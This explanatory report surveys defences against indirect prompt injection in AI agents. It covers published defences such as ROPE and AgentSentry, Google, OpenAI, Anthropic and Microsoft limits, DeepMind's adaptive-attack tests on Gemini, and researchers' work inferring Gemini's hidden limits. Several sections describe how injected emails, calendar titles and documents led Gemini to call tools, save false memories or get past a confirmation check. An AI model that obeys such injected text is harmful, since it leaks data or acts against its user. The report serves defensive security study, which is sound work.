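| CheckTool | *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* | AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b | 26.45% → 2.42% (strongest of three attacks) | 61.86% → 53.61% |
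| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 26.17% → 0% (average of three attacks) | 78.35% → 76.29% |

**ROPE.** A person or model first lists, once per environment, every tool that changes something or sends data, and marks its sensitive parameters, such as the recipient of a payment. For each new task, a model called the router reads the user's request and some trusted account facts, but no retrieved text. It then selects a rule for each parameter. Most rules accept values from one or more of three sources: the request itself, content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and the user's own records, such as past transactions. Let $f$ be the tool, $p$ a sensitive parameter and $x_p$ the value that the agent proposes for it. The call runs only if

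$$x_p\in \mathrm{Adm}_t\big(\pi_r(f,p)\big)\quad\text{for every sensitive parameter } p \text{ of } f$$

Here $\pi_r(f,p)$ is the rule selected for request $r$, and $\mathrm{Adm}_t$ is the set of values that the rule accepts at step $t$. The rule stays fixed during the task, but the set can grow as the agent reads more from accepted sources. If Anna announced her new address from her old, authenticated one, the agent can send to the new one. A stranger who only signs as Anna fails because the software checks the verified sender. The software also requires the whole address to match, so a trusted message containing "joann@example.org" does not make "ann@example.org" acceptable.

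Much of the benefit comes from choosing the rules for each task. When Ma and colleagues instead required every value to come from the request, task completion fell to 18.3%. When they accepted any value that existed in the environment, 30.6% of attacks succeeded. The results also depend on the router, the model that chooses the rules. The figures in the table rely on Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agent it protects. With three cheaper routers, between 1.6% and 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding these routers to loosen any default rule reduced this to zero, but the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks.

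Most of the legitimate tasks that ROPE still hinders depend on text a stranger could have written. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay her electricity bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE cannot tell the company's number from one an attacker inserted, so it refuses the payment. Across all the models and both benchmarks in the paper, ROPE had refused a call in 96 of the attack-free tasks that failed, and 83 of those 96 depended on such text.

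In ClawGuard, before the agent calls any tool, the model drafts rules from the user's request that list the websites, file locations and commands the task needs. The user can edit the rules before confirming them. For example, if she asks for a summary of three posts from a blog, saved in her reports folder, the rules allow the blog's website and that folder and block shell commands. The operator's fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, take precedence. ClawGuard asks the user to approve any call that no rule covers.

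On AgentDojo, ClawGuard reduced successful attacks to zero for all five models, though no attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 even without it. According to the paper's introduction, the defence was also perfect on InjecAgent, another benchmark, but the paper's results show defence rates of 99.08% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 99.82% for Qwen3.5. Most of the attacks on skill files that got past ClawGuard changed the content of the work, for example by biasing a review, which didn't require a suspicious tool call.

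Zhao and colleagues measured security with every approval request refused. Under that condition, the agent kept an average of 87.4% of its usefulness across the five models. The average rises to 95.1% with up to three approvals allowed per task, but they did not measure how many attacks would succeed if the user granted those approvals. People tend to approve such prompts out of habit, so the 95.1% should not be read alongside the attack rates.

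CheckTool is the method described earlier, in which software shows a tool's output to a model and watches for a further call. It reduces task completion much more with some models than with others. The share of tasks completed fell from 61.86% to 53.61% with gpt-oss-120b, but from 83.51% to 42.27% with qwen3-32b, which reasons at greater length. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* attributes the larger drop to the longer reasoning, which leads the model to mistake ordinary data for a trigger and delete it.

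The paper also tests a companion called ParseData, which prompts the model to state what data it expects from a tool and in what format, then passes on only that data. If the agent needs an email address, it receives the address without the comments field stored beside it. Running ParseData and then CheckTool reduced the strongest attack's success rate on gpt-oss-120b to 0.53%, but the agent completed only 48.45% of tasks. Neither method deals reliably with false data that is correctly formatted and triggers no extra call, such as the stranger's false address for Anna, a gap the paper acknowledges.

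**AgentSentry.** Whenever a tool returns content, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and runs the next step up to four times without carrying anything out. Each run combines either the user's message or a fixed probe, which asks whether the content is trying to direct the agent, with either the original content or a version with the suspected instructions removed. If the user's message leads to a call with the original content but not with the cleaned content, the removed passage probably caused the call. AgentSentry also requires supporting evidence from the probe. It then continues the task with the cleaned content and permits only calls whose sensitive arguments are supported by the user's request, the application's trusted state or the cleaned content.

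This is close to the comparison that Nassi and colleagues proposed. They left open whether to compare the tool's full arguments as well as its name, and AgentSentry does compare both. The calendar entry for Anna's dinner should pass, since the user asked for it and the cleaned email still contains the date. AgentSentry also keeps scores over three successive tool results to catch instructions that take effect only later.

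Continuing the task instead of stopping it seems to preserve most of the agent's usefulness. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 74.13% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.40% undefended, and AgentSentry intervened wrongly in only 2.06% of harmless tasks. But the method still depends on a model to identify suspicious passages, and the absence of successful attacks in the test doesn't prove that none can succeed. The release of AgentDojo that Zhang and colleagues used contains 949 attack cases. If those were a random sample, no successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. A determined attacker could succeed more often because they would not choose attacks at random.

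### Why the results cannot be ranked

Comparing the rows of the table is not enough to conclude that AgentSentry is the best of the four, and results for MELON, an older defence that three of these papers tested, show why. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked and flags tool calls that still appear, since the retrieved content must have caused them.

- On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues found that MELON cut successful attacks from 26.17% to 0.95%, while completed tasks fell from 78.35% to 56.70%.
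- On AgentDyn, Ma and colleagues found that agents with MELON completed no more than a sixth or so of the tasks.
- On skill files with GPT-5.4, Zhao and colleagues found that their version of MELON cut successful attacks only from 29.76% to 28.57%.

So the same idea looks nearly perfect, too burdensome to use, or almost useless, depending on the test. ROPE's results also vary by benchmark. Of its 51 failures against fixed attacks, 44 came from AgentDojo and 7 from AgentDyn, although AgentDyn has more attack cases per model.

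The measured benefit of a defence depends as much on the undefended model as on the benchmark. About a quarter of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and none succeeded against GPT-5.4 in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. A defence cannot show any improvement on a model that already resists every attack in the set. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so the large reductions in the table probably overstate what the same defences would add to a current assistant facing these published attacks. The loss in task performance may also differ on newer models, though it is not always larger or always smaller. With ClawGuard, GPT-5.4 completed 8.1% fewer tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 21.6% fewer, while CheckTool reduced performance most for the model that did best without it.

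Studies also define a successful attack differently. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge from the record of each run whether the attack had succeeded, whereas NetInjectBench checks a single tool call against a fixed answer. The average attack success rates in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* include a run with no attack, which necessarily scores zero and lowers the average by a quarter, so the table uses the paper's figure for the strongest attack.

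Most of these figures also come from fixed attacks. When Ma and colleagues used a program that rewrites each injection in response to the defence, the success rate against DRIFT, the strongest rival to ROPE on AgentDyn, rose from 7.1% to 28.5% with one model. The rate against ROPE barely changed. Testing several defences against the same attacks on the same models is far more informative than comparing figures from separate papers. But three of ROPE's five authors also helped create AgentDyn, and some of them worked on the attack program and on DRIFT. No independent team has yet repeated the comparison.

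### What a proof of security covers

ROPE comes with two proofs, each of a narrow guarantee. The main proof shows that if a parameter's rule names an accepted source, no value that appears only in text an attacker could have written can reach that parameter. The other shows that rewording an injection cannot change ROPE's decision about a given value, because ROPE never interprets the untrusted text. Rewording can still change which calls the agent attempts.

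The main proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that the list of sensitive tools and parameters is complete, and that the user's records stay free of values from untrusted sources. The agent itself could violate the last assumption, for instance by copying a stranger's account number into the user's list of payees and later treating that list as trusted. Ma and colleagues therefore prove that the records stay free of untrusted values as long as every value the agent writes into them either passes a check at least as strict as the checks on its later uses or is generated by the platform itself.

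All 51 successful attacks on ROPE fall outside what its proof covers. In 21 cases, the harm was in the text of a message to a recipient the user had chosen. ROPE checks the recipient but cannot restrict the wording, because the user asked the agent to write it. In 7 cases, the user had let text that an attacker could edit determine a sensitive value, and the rule for that value did not restrict its source. An attacker could also steer the agent towards the wrong trusted value, such as the account of someone else the user has paid before.

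The other designs have similar gaps. Plan-then-execute fixes which tools the agent can call but not what it passes to them. Taint tracking can guarantee where an argument came from but not that the argument is correct, since Anna's own email may contain a mistake or someone may have taken over her account.

In the remaining 23 cases, the agent recommended a hotel that the injection promoted. The harm was in the agent's answer to the user and involved no tool call, so the software had nothing to check.

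## What have vendors said about their own limits?

The ROPE paper states ROPE's rule, so a reader can tell whether it would refuse a given payment. Vendors describe their products less exactly. Some of their pages only name a layer of defence, such as "user confirmation for sensitive actions", while others give a rule precise enough to predict whether the assistant will block a particular call.

### Google's five layers

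Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a post from June of that year, mostly names layers. It covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, Google's suite of mail, calendar and office programs. Besides training the model on known attacks, Google lists five protections:

- Content classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Depending on how much they flag, Gemini blocks the response, leaves out the unsafe parts or answers normally. Google was still rolling these classifiers out at the time.
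- Reminders placed around the content tell the model to stick to the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. Google calls this "security thought reinforcement".
- Gemini does not display images from external addresses, because loading such an image can carry data to an attacker. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers suspicious.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm "certain actions".
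- A notice tells the user when one of these defences has dealt with an attack, and links to a help page.

The ban on external images is a rule in the strict sense because readers can use it to predict what Gemini will do with any such image. The confirmation layer is much vaguer. Google's only example is deleting a calendar event, which it says "may" lead to a request for confirmation. In the accompanying screenshot, the user has asked Gemini to delete her Saturday events and no stranger's text is involved, so the confirmation request may depend on the action alone. If a plumber's email contains an instruction to unlock the door, the user cannot tell from the post whether Gemini would ask her first, refuse or obey. The post also doesn't explain whether reading the email changes what Gemini is allowed to do afterwards.

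Google gives no success rate for attacks on the product. The only percentage in the post, 99.9%, is the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocks.

### How DeepMind tested Gemini

Google DeepMind had published detailed figures a month earlier for Gemini without the protections that surround it in products. In the test that Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the conversation already contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise her latest email or a meeting invitation, and the retrieved text contains an injection. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a correctly formed tool call that sends the private information to the attacker.

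The attacker cannot see the conversation, so a useful injection has to work in many different ones. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the private detail and $x$ the injected text. The attacker looks for the $x$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,d}\big[A\big(G(q,d,x),\,d\big)\big]$$

where $G$ is Gemini's output and $A$ equals 1 if that output contains the call that leaks $d$, and 0 otherwise. Three automated programs searched for such texts. Shi and colleagues then took the best injection each program had found and measured its success on 500 invented conversations that the program had not used. The figures therefore describe a capable attacker's best attempt, not an average one.

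The team tested Gemini 2.0 without defences on twelve combinations of private detail, tool and text format. In each combination, at least one program found an injection that worked in more than 70% of conversations. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

They then compared eight defences, using the calendar invitation and the passport number. Without any defence, the best attack in this setting succeeded every time. The table gives the highest success rate any of the three programs achieved against each defence.

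| Defence | How it works | Attacks written for the undefended model | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Describes injections and shows some before the retrieved text arrives | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions between them | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
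| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an injection has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Asks another model whether the response follows instructions in the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
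| User-instruction classifier | Asks another model whether the response is plausible given only the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

For the last column, the programs ran their search against the model with the defence in place, as an attacker who knew about it would. Shi and colleagues argue that any claim of robustness needs such a test, since a defence can look strong merely because nobody has targeted it yet. Against Spotlighting, for example, one program's injections succeeded 18.0% of the time when written for the undefended model and 82.4% of the time when adapted to the defence.

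In 8 of the 24 pairings of program and defence, the adapted injections did worse than the old ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model safer. An attacker can still use the old injection, so the higher of the two success rates is the fairer measure of each defence. By that measure, only the warning and the user-instruction classifier kept the attack success rate below 11%.

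The warning forbids the model to reveal private information, which is a problem when the user wants to share some. The classifier never receives the retrieved text, so, like the plan-then-execute pattern, it would struggle with a request such as "do what Anna's email asks". The test involved one extra tool call in a single turn, and Shi and colleagues think the warning and the classifiers are probably too closely tailored to this simple set-up.

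The team also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when the programs wrote new injections for Gemini 2.5, the best of them still succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email test and 94.6% in the calendar test. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Across both tests and all three programs, the average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. The paper describes this as a reduction of roughly 47%, but the figure is in percentage points.

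Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning had already limited the same kind of attack to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0, so in this setting a sentence in the prompt reduced successful attacks far more than the training did. Shi and colleagues conclude that training is necessary but that nobody should rely on it alone, and recommend combining it with systems like CaMeL. Their figures date from spring 2025 and leave out the product's other defences, so they do not show how often attacks on Gemini succeed today.

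### Google since then

In an April 2026 post, Gavish named another kind of limit in Workspace, "tool chaining policies". A central policy engine holds the settings for these, along with settings for links and "baseline tool calls". Google can change these settings without retraining a model, so it can respond quickly to a new attack. The post confirms that Google has rules about sequences of tool calls, but Gavish does not say which sequences are forbidden or whether the rules apply only when untrusted content is present. Anyone who learned a rule would also have to allow for Google changing it later.

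Gavish also explains that Google measures its defences by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs, once with a given defence and once without. He reports that training has reduced the attacks' success rate, but he does not give the rate before or after.

Google has been more specific about the agent in its Chrome browser, which can click and type on websites for the user. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes two lists that the browser keeps for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Before the agent can add a site, a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the task. That component never receives untrusted web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. An agent that is collecting a recipe on one site and filling a shopping basket on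 another should therefore be unable to open the user's bank website, whatever the recipe page contains.

That is the full design. The first version was simpler and tracked only the second list, the sites on which the agent may act.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, and it can veto the action and make the agent plan again. This resembles the user-instruction classifier that did best in the DeepMind tests. Those tests are only indirect evidence for the critic because they used single-step tasks, while a browsing task can take dozens of steps.

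Chrome also asks the user for confirmation, and here Parker's wording varies with how firm the rule is:

- The agent asks before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Ordinary code checks the address against a list. With the list, anyone could predict the result exactly, but the post doesn't include it.
- The agent asks before it signs in to a site through Google's password manager. This rule has no exceptions in the post, so it does predict what will happen.
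- Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and ask. A model makes at least part of this judgement, and it can miss a case.

Code also blocks web addresses that the model writes itself unless they are known public ones. Google continuously runs automated attacks against the agent and uses their success rate to guide its engineers, but Parker does not publish that rate. The company offers up to $20,000 for reports that demonstrate a breach of these boundaries.

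### OpenAI on links and Lockdown Mode

The most exact rule these companies have published concerns links, which can leak private data through the web address itself. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains that ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. The crawler that builds the index cannot access users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's data.

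Suppose ChatGPT reads an injected instruction to open a page on the plumber's site with the user's door code added to the address. The plumber's price list may be in the index, but the address with the code almost certainly isn't, so ChatGPT should not load it automatically. A reader can predict this without knowing how the model works or whether anyone has detected an injection. But she can't predict whether ChatGPT will warn the user and let them decide or tell the agent to try another site, because OpenAI allows for both.

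OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and rejected it. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a trusted address can lead to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, which people learn to click through. The exact-address rule has a drawback too. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links*, some sites ask the company not to catalogue them, so ChatGPT asks the user to approve every link to them.

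OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and describes it as a way to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party. That description alone suggests that an address with nothing private in it would pass, but under the January rule, even a harmless address needs approval or a detour if it isn't in the index. The March post also lists where the mechanism applies, including page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long investigations.

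The March post also explains why OpenAI wants these limits. The company has found that effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use to deceive customer service staff, and that classifiers usually miss them. Firms limit how much staff can refund because they expect that someone will eventually fool an employee, and OpenAI applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It reports that most attempts to extract information from ChatGPT fail because the model is trained to refuse, but it gives no overall rate. Its only figure is for one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked in half of the tests with a particular user request.

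Lockdown Mode, the optional setting that limits browsing to stored pages, is almost as predictable as the link rule. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting prevents ChatGPT from using Deep Research or agent mode, downloading files for analysis or retrieving images from the web. Users also cannot give code written in Canvas (an editing workspace) access to the network. The setting does not change memory or file uploads, so an injection in an uploaded file might still save a false "fact" to memory. Nor does it affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

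The rule becomes less clear when ChatGPT connects to other services. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to these services and any action that changes something in them "when those actions conflict with its security protections". A user who had connected her door lock could not tell from this wording whether Lockdown Mode would block the unlock call. In workspaces managed by an organisation, the administrator decides which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might see, and acknowledges that data may still leak through permitted apps or undiscovered techniques.

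OpenAI shows an "Elevated Risk" label for some features outside Lockdown Mode, such as network access in Codex. The label is a warning and does not restrict the features.

### Anthropic's figures and Microsoft's layers

Anthropic has published more numbers about attacks on its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. When it launched a preview in August 2025, it blocked Claude from several categories of website, including financial services and pirated content. It reported that new protections cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% when Claude worked without asking for permission. Anthropic later reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with further safeguards, and wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk".

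Anthropic's current safety advice for the extension puts the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 below 0.08% on an internal test that combines attack techniques known to be effective. The same advice describes a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude carries out actions it assesses as lower-risk and blocks or stops at anything that looks unsafe. A user cannot tell from these category names whether Claude will click a particular button. The automated check can also see the latest screenshot, which gives it more context than Chrome's critic has but exposes it to any malicious text visible on the page.

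According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model) lists no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true success rate could still be nearly 3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

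Opus 4.8 has a published attack success rate below 0.08% on one test and of 5.5% on another. Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference, since 15 independent tries at 0.08% each would succeed at least once about 1.2% of the time. Differences in the attacks and the surrounding safeguards probably account for the rest. The fall from 23.6% to zero is evidence of progress, but the figures don't come from the same measurement repeated over time.

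*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists the company's layers of defence: hardened system prompts, Spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, and tools that detect injections. Google also uses Spotlighting in Chrome. In the DeepMind tests, adapted attacks overcame Spotlighting 82.4% of the time, but those tests used one version of it on an older Gemini model with no other defence, so the rate against Microsoft's products could be very different. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

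In a separate investigation of assistant memory, Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prewritten request that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft says it has added protections against prompt injection to its Copilot assistant and continues to add more. A rule that applies only to retrieved text may not cover these prompts, because the company's words arrive where the user's own message would normally be.

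### The limits side by side

Google and OpenAI each have two rows below because each company's products have different limits. "Not stated" means that the vendor's posts and help pages discussed above don't cover the point. A dash means no claim either way.

| Vendor and product | What activates the limit | Which tools it covers | How long it lasts | What lifts it | Published success rate for attacks |
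|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini app and Workspace | Suspicious content or links, and "certain actions"; for tool chaining, not stated | Deleting a calendar event is the one example; full list not stated | Not stated | The user's confirmation, for some actions | Not stated for the product; DeepMind published rates for the model alone in 2025 |
| Google, agent in Chrome | A new site, a sensitive site, a sign-in, or an action that is consequential or does not fit the task | Page visits, clicks, typing, password manager, calls to other tools | Lists of sites last for the session; otherwise not stated | Approval by the checking component or the user, depending on the action | Not stated |
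| OpenAI, link checks in ChatGPT | An exact address that the public index lacks | Automatic loading of pages and images; also Atlas and Deep Research | Applies to each address separately | The user's approval, where ChatGPT offers it | Not stated, except 50% for one attack from 2025 |
| OpenAI, Lockdown Mode | The user or an administrator switches it on | Live browsing, web images, Deep Research, agent mode, Canvas networking, file downloads, some app actions | Until someone switches it off | On personal accounts, the user, for one chat or entirely; in managed workspaces, an administrator | Not stated |
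| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | An action that looks unsafe, in "Automatically approve" | Actions in the browser | — | — | Below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, on an internal test |
| Microsoft | Named layers: hardened prompts, Spotlighting, detection tools | — | — | — | — |

The clearest rules in the table apply whether or not a stranger's text is in the context. ChatGPT checks an address the same way after a malicious email as after a harmless question, and Chrome's agent asks before every sign-in through the password manager. Such rules are easier for users to understand, and easier to publish because the vendor doesn't have to explain how it decides which text is untrusted. But they cover only a few kinds of action, and a rule that ignores the context interrupts harmless tasks as often as dangerous ones.

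In its posts on Gemini in Workspace, Google leaves out the details that a tool restriction depends on. For example, if a user has Gemini summarise an email from a plumber and then asks it to turn off the hall light, Google does not say whether the email still affects what Gemini may do. Outside researchers have tried to work this out from Gemini's behaviour.

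## How were Gemini's unpublished limits inferred from outside?

The best-documented attempt began in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, was testing which tools untrusted content could trigger. Google called these tools extensions. The Flights, Hotels and YouTube extensions looked up public information, while the Workspace extension gave access to the user's mail and documents.

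### Four extensions ran and Workspace did not

Rehberger published his results in Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini* in February 2024. Untrusted content could make the assistant call Flights, Hotels and YouTube. In one test it called four extensions at once, but not Workspace. Rehberger concluded that Google had built in a mitigation that stops Gemini from calling some tools in the turn when untrusted data arrives. He also thought Google had foreseen the threat, because the extensions that ran gave no access to personal information. In terms of the basic rule, this limit lasts one turn, and $S$ includes Workspace but not the public lookups.

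An ignored injection, a classifier that removed the whole text or a general fault in tool calls would have stopped all five of the calls Rehberger tried, but only the Workspace call was missing. Testing Workspace alone would not have ruled out these explanations.

A missing Workspace call is stronger evidence of a limit when other calls in the same test go through. Suppose there is no limit, the model takes up an injection with probability $f$, and each call it then attempts succeeds with probability $r$. A test of Workspace alone ends without a call with probability $1-fr$, which is 52.5% for the invented values $f=0.5$ and $r=0.95$. If four other calls have gone through, the model has evidently taken up the injection, so the probability that the Workspace call is missing by accident is only $1-r$, or 5%. A strict limit would stop the call every time in both tests. The missing call is therefore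 about 1.9 times as likely with a limit as without one in the test of Workspace alone, and 20 times as likely in the test with several tools. This rough calculation assumes that the instruction to call Workspace was as clear as the others and that the calls fail independently.

This test does not rule out explanations that affect only Workspace, such as a fault in the extension. In *Intermittent "Function call doesn't exist" error with Google Workspace Extension (April 2026)* (2026), a user of Google's developer forum reported that the calendar tool had failed about 40% of the time over three days, apparently because the system could not find the function. The figure is unreliable because the user ran the task only about once a day and had Gemini write the error description, but the report shows how a missing call can have nothing to do with security.

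A classifier could also have removed only the text that concerned Workspace. Gemini can do this today, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, but it is unknown whether Bard did in 2023. Google may instead have trained the model to be more careful with private data, without any rule in code.

Rehberger also found that the limit did not carry over to later turns. Because Workspace worked in those turns, a broken extension probably doesn't explain the earlier result. The finding is weaker evidence against the other two explanations, a classifier and a trained model, because either might also treat a later turn differently. He does not say how many trials he ran for either result.

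Even if a rule exists, its condition is uncertain. According to *Delayed Tool Invocation*, a set of third-party notes on a talk Rehberger gave in March 2026, the Workspace tool may become available when the user's own message concerns mail or calendars. The rule would then depend on explicit requests, like the version of the basic rule with $R(q)$. Both this rule and a strict one-turn block predict the 2023 result if the user had asked about something else, such as an image. If she asks about her mail and one of the messages contains an injection, only the strict block would stop further Workspace calls.

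Rehberger reported the behaviour to Google in November 2023. Google said it was tracking the issue, but that doesn't confirm his account of the rule.

### The limit that "appears" to cover memory

In February 2025, Rehberger extended his conclusion to Gemini's memory, writing in Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* that the mitigation "appears to also apply to the memory tool". He demonstrated that text in an uploaded document could lead Gemini to save false facts in a later turn.

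That demonstration is almost no evidence for the limit, because a later save would succeed whether Gemini blocked the memory tool only in the turn in which the document arrived or never blocked it. The informative test would be to try saving a memory in that same turn while also requesting some harmless tools. Rehberger may well have tried this, and his use of "appears" suggests that he had seen something, but he doesn't describe such a test in the post.

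Memory is convenient to test because Gemini shows a notice when it saves a fact and lists all saved facts on a page the user can open. The tester therefore doesn't have to rely on the assistant's own account of what it did.

Rehberger reported the finding to Google in December 2024. Google rated it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it. He objected that the effect on an individual user could still be significant. Neither the rating nor the rest of his account of the exchange establishes whether a same-turn limit on memory existed.

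### A ban on one agent starting another

According to Nassi, Cohen and Yair, Gemini already isolated each agent's context and let only the orchestrator launch agents. They also recommend both measures, which is odd if Gemini already had them.

The paper cites no document for these guardrails and reports no test of them. A black-box test could hardly show that an agent's context stays private, because the tester never sees that context. The team met Google's staff online on 6 March 2025, but the paper does not attribute its description of the guardrails to them.

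A year later, Yair described some of the team's failed attempts in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), written for SafeBreach, the security company where he works. He recalled that when the team tried to chain agents, an injection could not immediately activate an unrelated one. The inference that Gemini bans this therefore seems to rest at least partly on failed attempts that the earlier paper left out.

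Those failures fit both a ban on chaining and Rehberger's rule. A test within one agent could distinguish between the two rules. Under a ban on chaining, an injected event title could still make the calendar agent delete an event at once, since the same agent reads and deletes events. Rehberger's rule would stop the deletion because it bars sensitive tools in that turn. The paper includes a deleted event, but Gemini deleted it in a later turn, when neither rule would have prevented it.

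Nassi and colleagues also wrote that the five layers in Google's published description "were ineffective or weren't deployed" during their study. They inferred this from the success of their attacks, which is good evidence that the layers did not stop those particular attacks. But a missing defence and a failed one look the same from outside, so the attacks can't show which it was. The timing doesn't settle it either, because the team reported its findings in February 2025 and Google published the description in June. The claim also covers all five layers together, though a given attack may not test every layer. An attack that opens a window, for example, does not test the ban on external images.

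Google asked the team on 26 June 2025 to include its response in the paper. The full version is more specific about confirmations than Google's post from that month, and describes explicit approval for risky operations that involve Workspace data, device control or interactions between applications. Google also reported better detection of unsafe links and a content classifier, and said it had rerun the original attacks with many variations. It called the attack scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of them working on their own accounts. Google didn't mention a ban on one agent starting another, so the guardrails described in the paper remain neither confirmed nor denied by its response.

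The closest thing to confirmation came in 2026. In March, Nicolas Lidzborski of Google gave a conference talk on Workspace security, summarized by a third party in *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026). In the design he presented, the orchestrator tracks where data came from and restricts what the assistant can do next. For example, it blocks external fetches after the assistant has accessed Workspace data. In April, Gavish wrote that Google has policies on tool chaining.

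This is the kind of rule Rehberger had inferred, but it doesn't show that Google had one in 2023. According to the same summary, Google had protected the data in the calendar attacks but overlooked home controls. That fits a rule about private data somewhat better than it fits a general ban on chaining, which would have covered the home agent too. But the remark is second-hand, and it may refer only to what happened in later turns.

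### A check on the user's reply

Yair returned to Gemini in 2025 and tested its voice assistant on Android, which can read notifications aloud. Instructions that waited for a later turn had worked in the earlier research, but Gemini now refused them in all of his attempts. SafeBreach does not state how many he made. Gemini still carried out the action if the user asked for it herself, or if she said yes to a question about it in Gemini's last message.

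From this, Yair inferred that a check compares the user's last message with Gemini's last output to determine whether a "yes" makes sense as permission. He wrote that this is how the mitigation "probably functioned", and he found that it could be circumvented.

His evidence has the same strength as Rehberger's test with several extensions. The same action failed in one situation and succeeded in two others, so a disconnected window or a broken home agent cannot explain the refusals. But several mechanisms would produce this pattern:

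- Google may have added a separate check of the kind Yair describes.
- He may have met the confirmations that Google had announced in June. If Gemini asks for approval in its own words, a "yes" after such a question is simply the confirmation.
- Google may have trained the model to treat a "yes" as an answer to the last question, as a person would.
- A classifier may have recognised text that tries to schedule a later action, and missed text that leads to an ordinary question.

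Google does check intent in another product, Google Cloud's platform for business agents, which compares proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with plain-language rules before they run, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. *Surviving the Perfect Storm*, the companion page to Lidzborski's talk, lists this design among its resources. Both make Yair's deduction more plausible, but neither shows that the consumer assistant had such a check in the summer of 2025.

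Yair reported his findings on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated them. This does not settle whether his deduction was right, because Google described a change it made after his report, not the protection he had encountered earlier. A content classifier also examines text for malicious instructions, whereas the check Yair deduced examines the exchange between the user and the assistant.

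The change happened on Google's servers, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so users had no app update to install. This makes outside testing harder, because a researcher who repeats a test on the same phone and app version may unknowingly be testing a different system.

### Why did the memory tests disagree?

Rehberger got Gemini to save a false memory in a later turn. Yair wrote in 2026 that his team had earlier tried and failed to do this and to schedule recurring actions, although the same approach had worked for every other tool. It seemed to him that Google had a stricter check on features with lasting effects.

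The 2025 paper did not mention the failures. In it, Nassi and colleagues wrote that they left out a memory demonstration because Rehberger had already published one. They still rated the attack "very likely", as they did almost all the others.

Yair's stricter check is one possible reason for the disagreement, but there are others:

- **Date.** Rehberger reported his result in December 2024 and the team reported its attacks in February 2025. Google may have changed something in between.
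- **Source of the text.** Rehberger used an uploaded document, while most of the team's attacks used the titles of calendar invitations. A title leaves less room for text, and Google may filter the two differently.
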